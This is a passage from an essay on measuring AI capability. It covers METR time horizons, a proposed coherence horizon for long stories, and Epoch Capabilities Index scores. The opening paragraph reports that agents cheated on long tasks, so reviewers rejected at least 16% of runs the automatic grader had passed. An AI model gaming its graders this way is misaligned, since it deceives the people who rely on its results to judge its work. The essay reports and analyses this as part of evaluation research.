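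Some successes may not be real. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the marking program had passed, because the agents had cheated. An agent's time horizon also depends on how it is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that model's horizon at about 15 to 40 minutes when it cannot write out its reasoning, though on a different set of tasks.

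The choice of tasks is the main limit on what METR's results can show about writing. The original set consists mostly of software problems with checkable answers, and METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a chapter works is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so a week-long horizon for software is not evidence that a model can write good prose that would take a person a week.

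### Could stories have a horizon too?

Researchers could define a coherence horizon as the length at which half of a system's stories contain no contradiction. Like METR's measure, it would use a unit everyone understands and would keep rising after short tests had stopped showing any difference. It would have one advantage over METR's measure, because researchers can ask for the same story at 10,000 and 100,000 words, whereas METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in kind as well as length.

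The first difficulty in measuring a model's horizon for stories is deciding what counts as success, which no program can settle by running the story. If success means having no contradictions, the horizon is the length at which half of the model's stories have none. If contradictions occur at random, that length is 0.69 divided by the average number of contradictions per word. The published error rates would then give GPT-5 a horizon of about 61,000 words, far beyond the lengths tested, and the later GPT-5.6 Luna a horizon of about 870 words. This gap is mainly due to different judges counting errors under different rules.

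Word count is also a poor measure of difficulty. A sonnet may take longer to write than a ten-page letter. METR requires a long task to be a single piece of work, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, a book of 100 unconnected tales is a short task done 100 times. A horizon for stories would have to measure how much each part depends on the others, and there is no standard unit for that.

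Finally, a novel can contain a dozen contradictions and still be excellent, whereas a program that fails its tests doesn't work. Conan Doyle's stories contain enough contradictions that he would have had a short coherence horizon. Researchers could use this measure, like error density, to compare systems under one judge, but not to rate literary quality or to compare results with METR's hours.

### Gains that fluent paragraphs no longer show

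Readers were close to guessing about GPT-3's news articles in 2020, and most still are with newer models. A general measure has to come from harder tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which rests on the same kind of statistics as Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. Each model gets an ability score, each test gets a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines how likely the model is to succeed:

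p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This formula also explains why short passages stopped being useful for telling models apart. Two hypothetical models with abilities of 5 and 7 would succeed 99.3% and 99.9% of the time on an easy test with a difficulty of 0, such as writing a grammatical paragraph. Telling them apart would take well over a thousand paragraphs from each. On a test with a difficulty of 6, they would succeed 27% and 73% of the time, and about 15 attempts from each would be enough.

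In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the real index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch later revised Astra's score to 169, and reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Readers had stopped being able to pick out GPT-3's articles four years before that date.

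The pace of capability gains may have increased as well. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

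Index points have no everyday meaning, unlike METR's hours, and a model that scores 174 isn't a fixed percentage more capable than one that scores 169. The two measures may still be similar. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled and plotted their models' general ability scores, the scores were almost identical to METR's original time horizons.

A single score also hides differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 points but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Mathematics and programming both have checkable answers, yet the leading models can rank differently in each, so there is little reason to expect the quality of a model's prose to predict either. The index is also an imperfect guide to useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of them,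 including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
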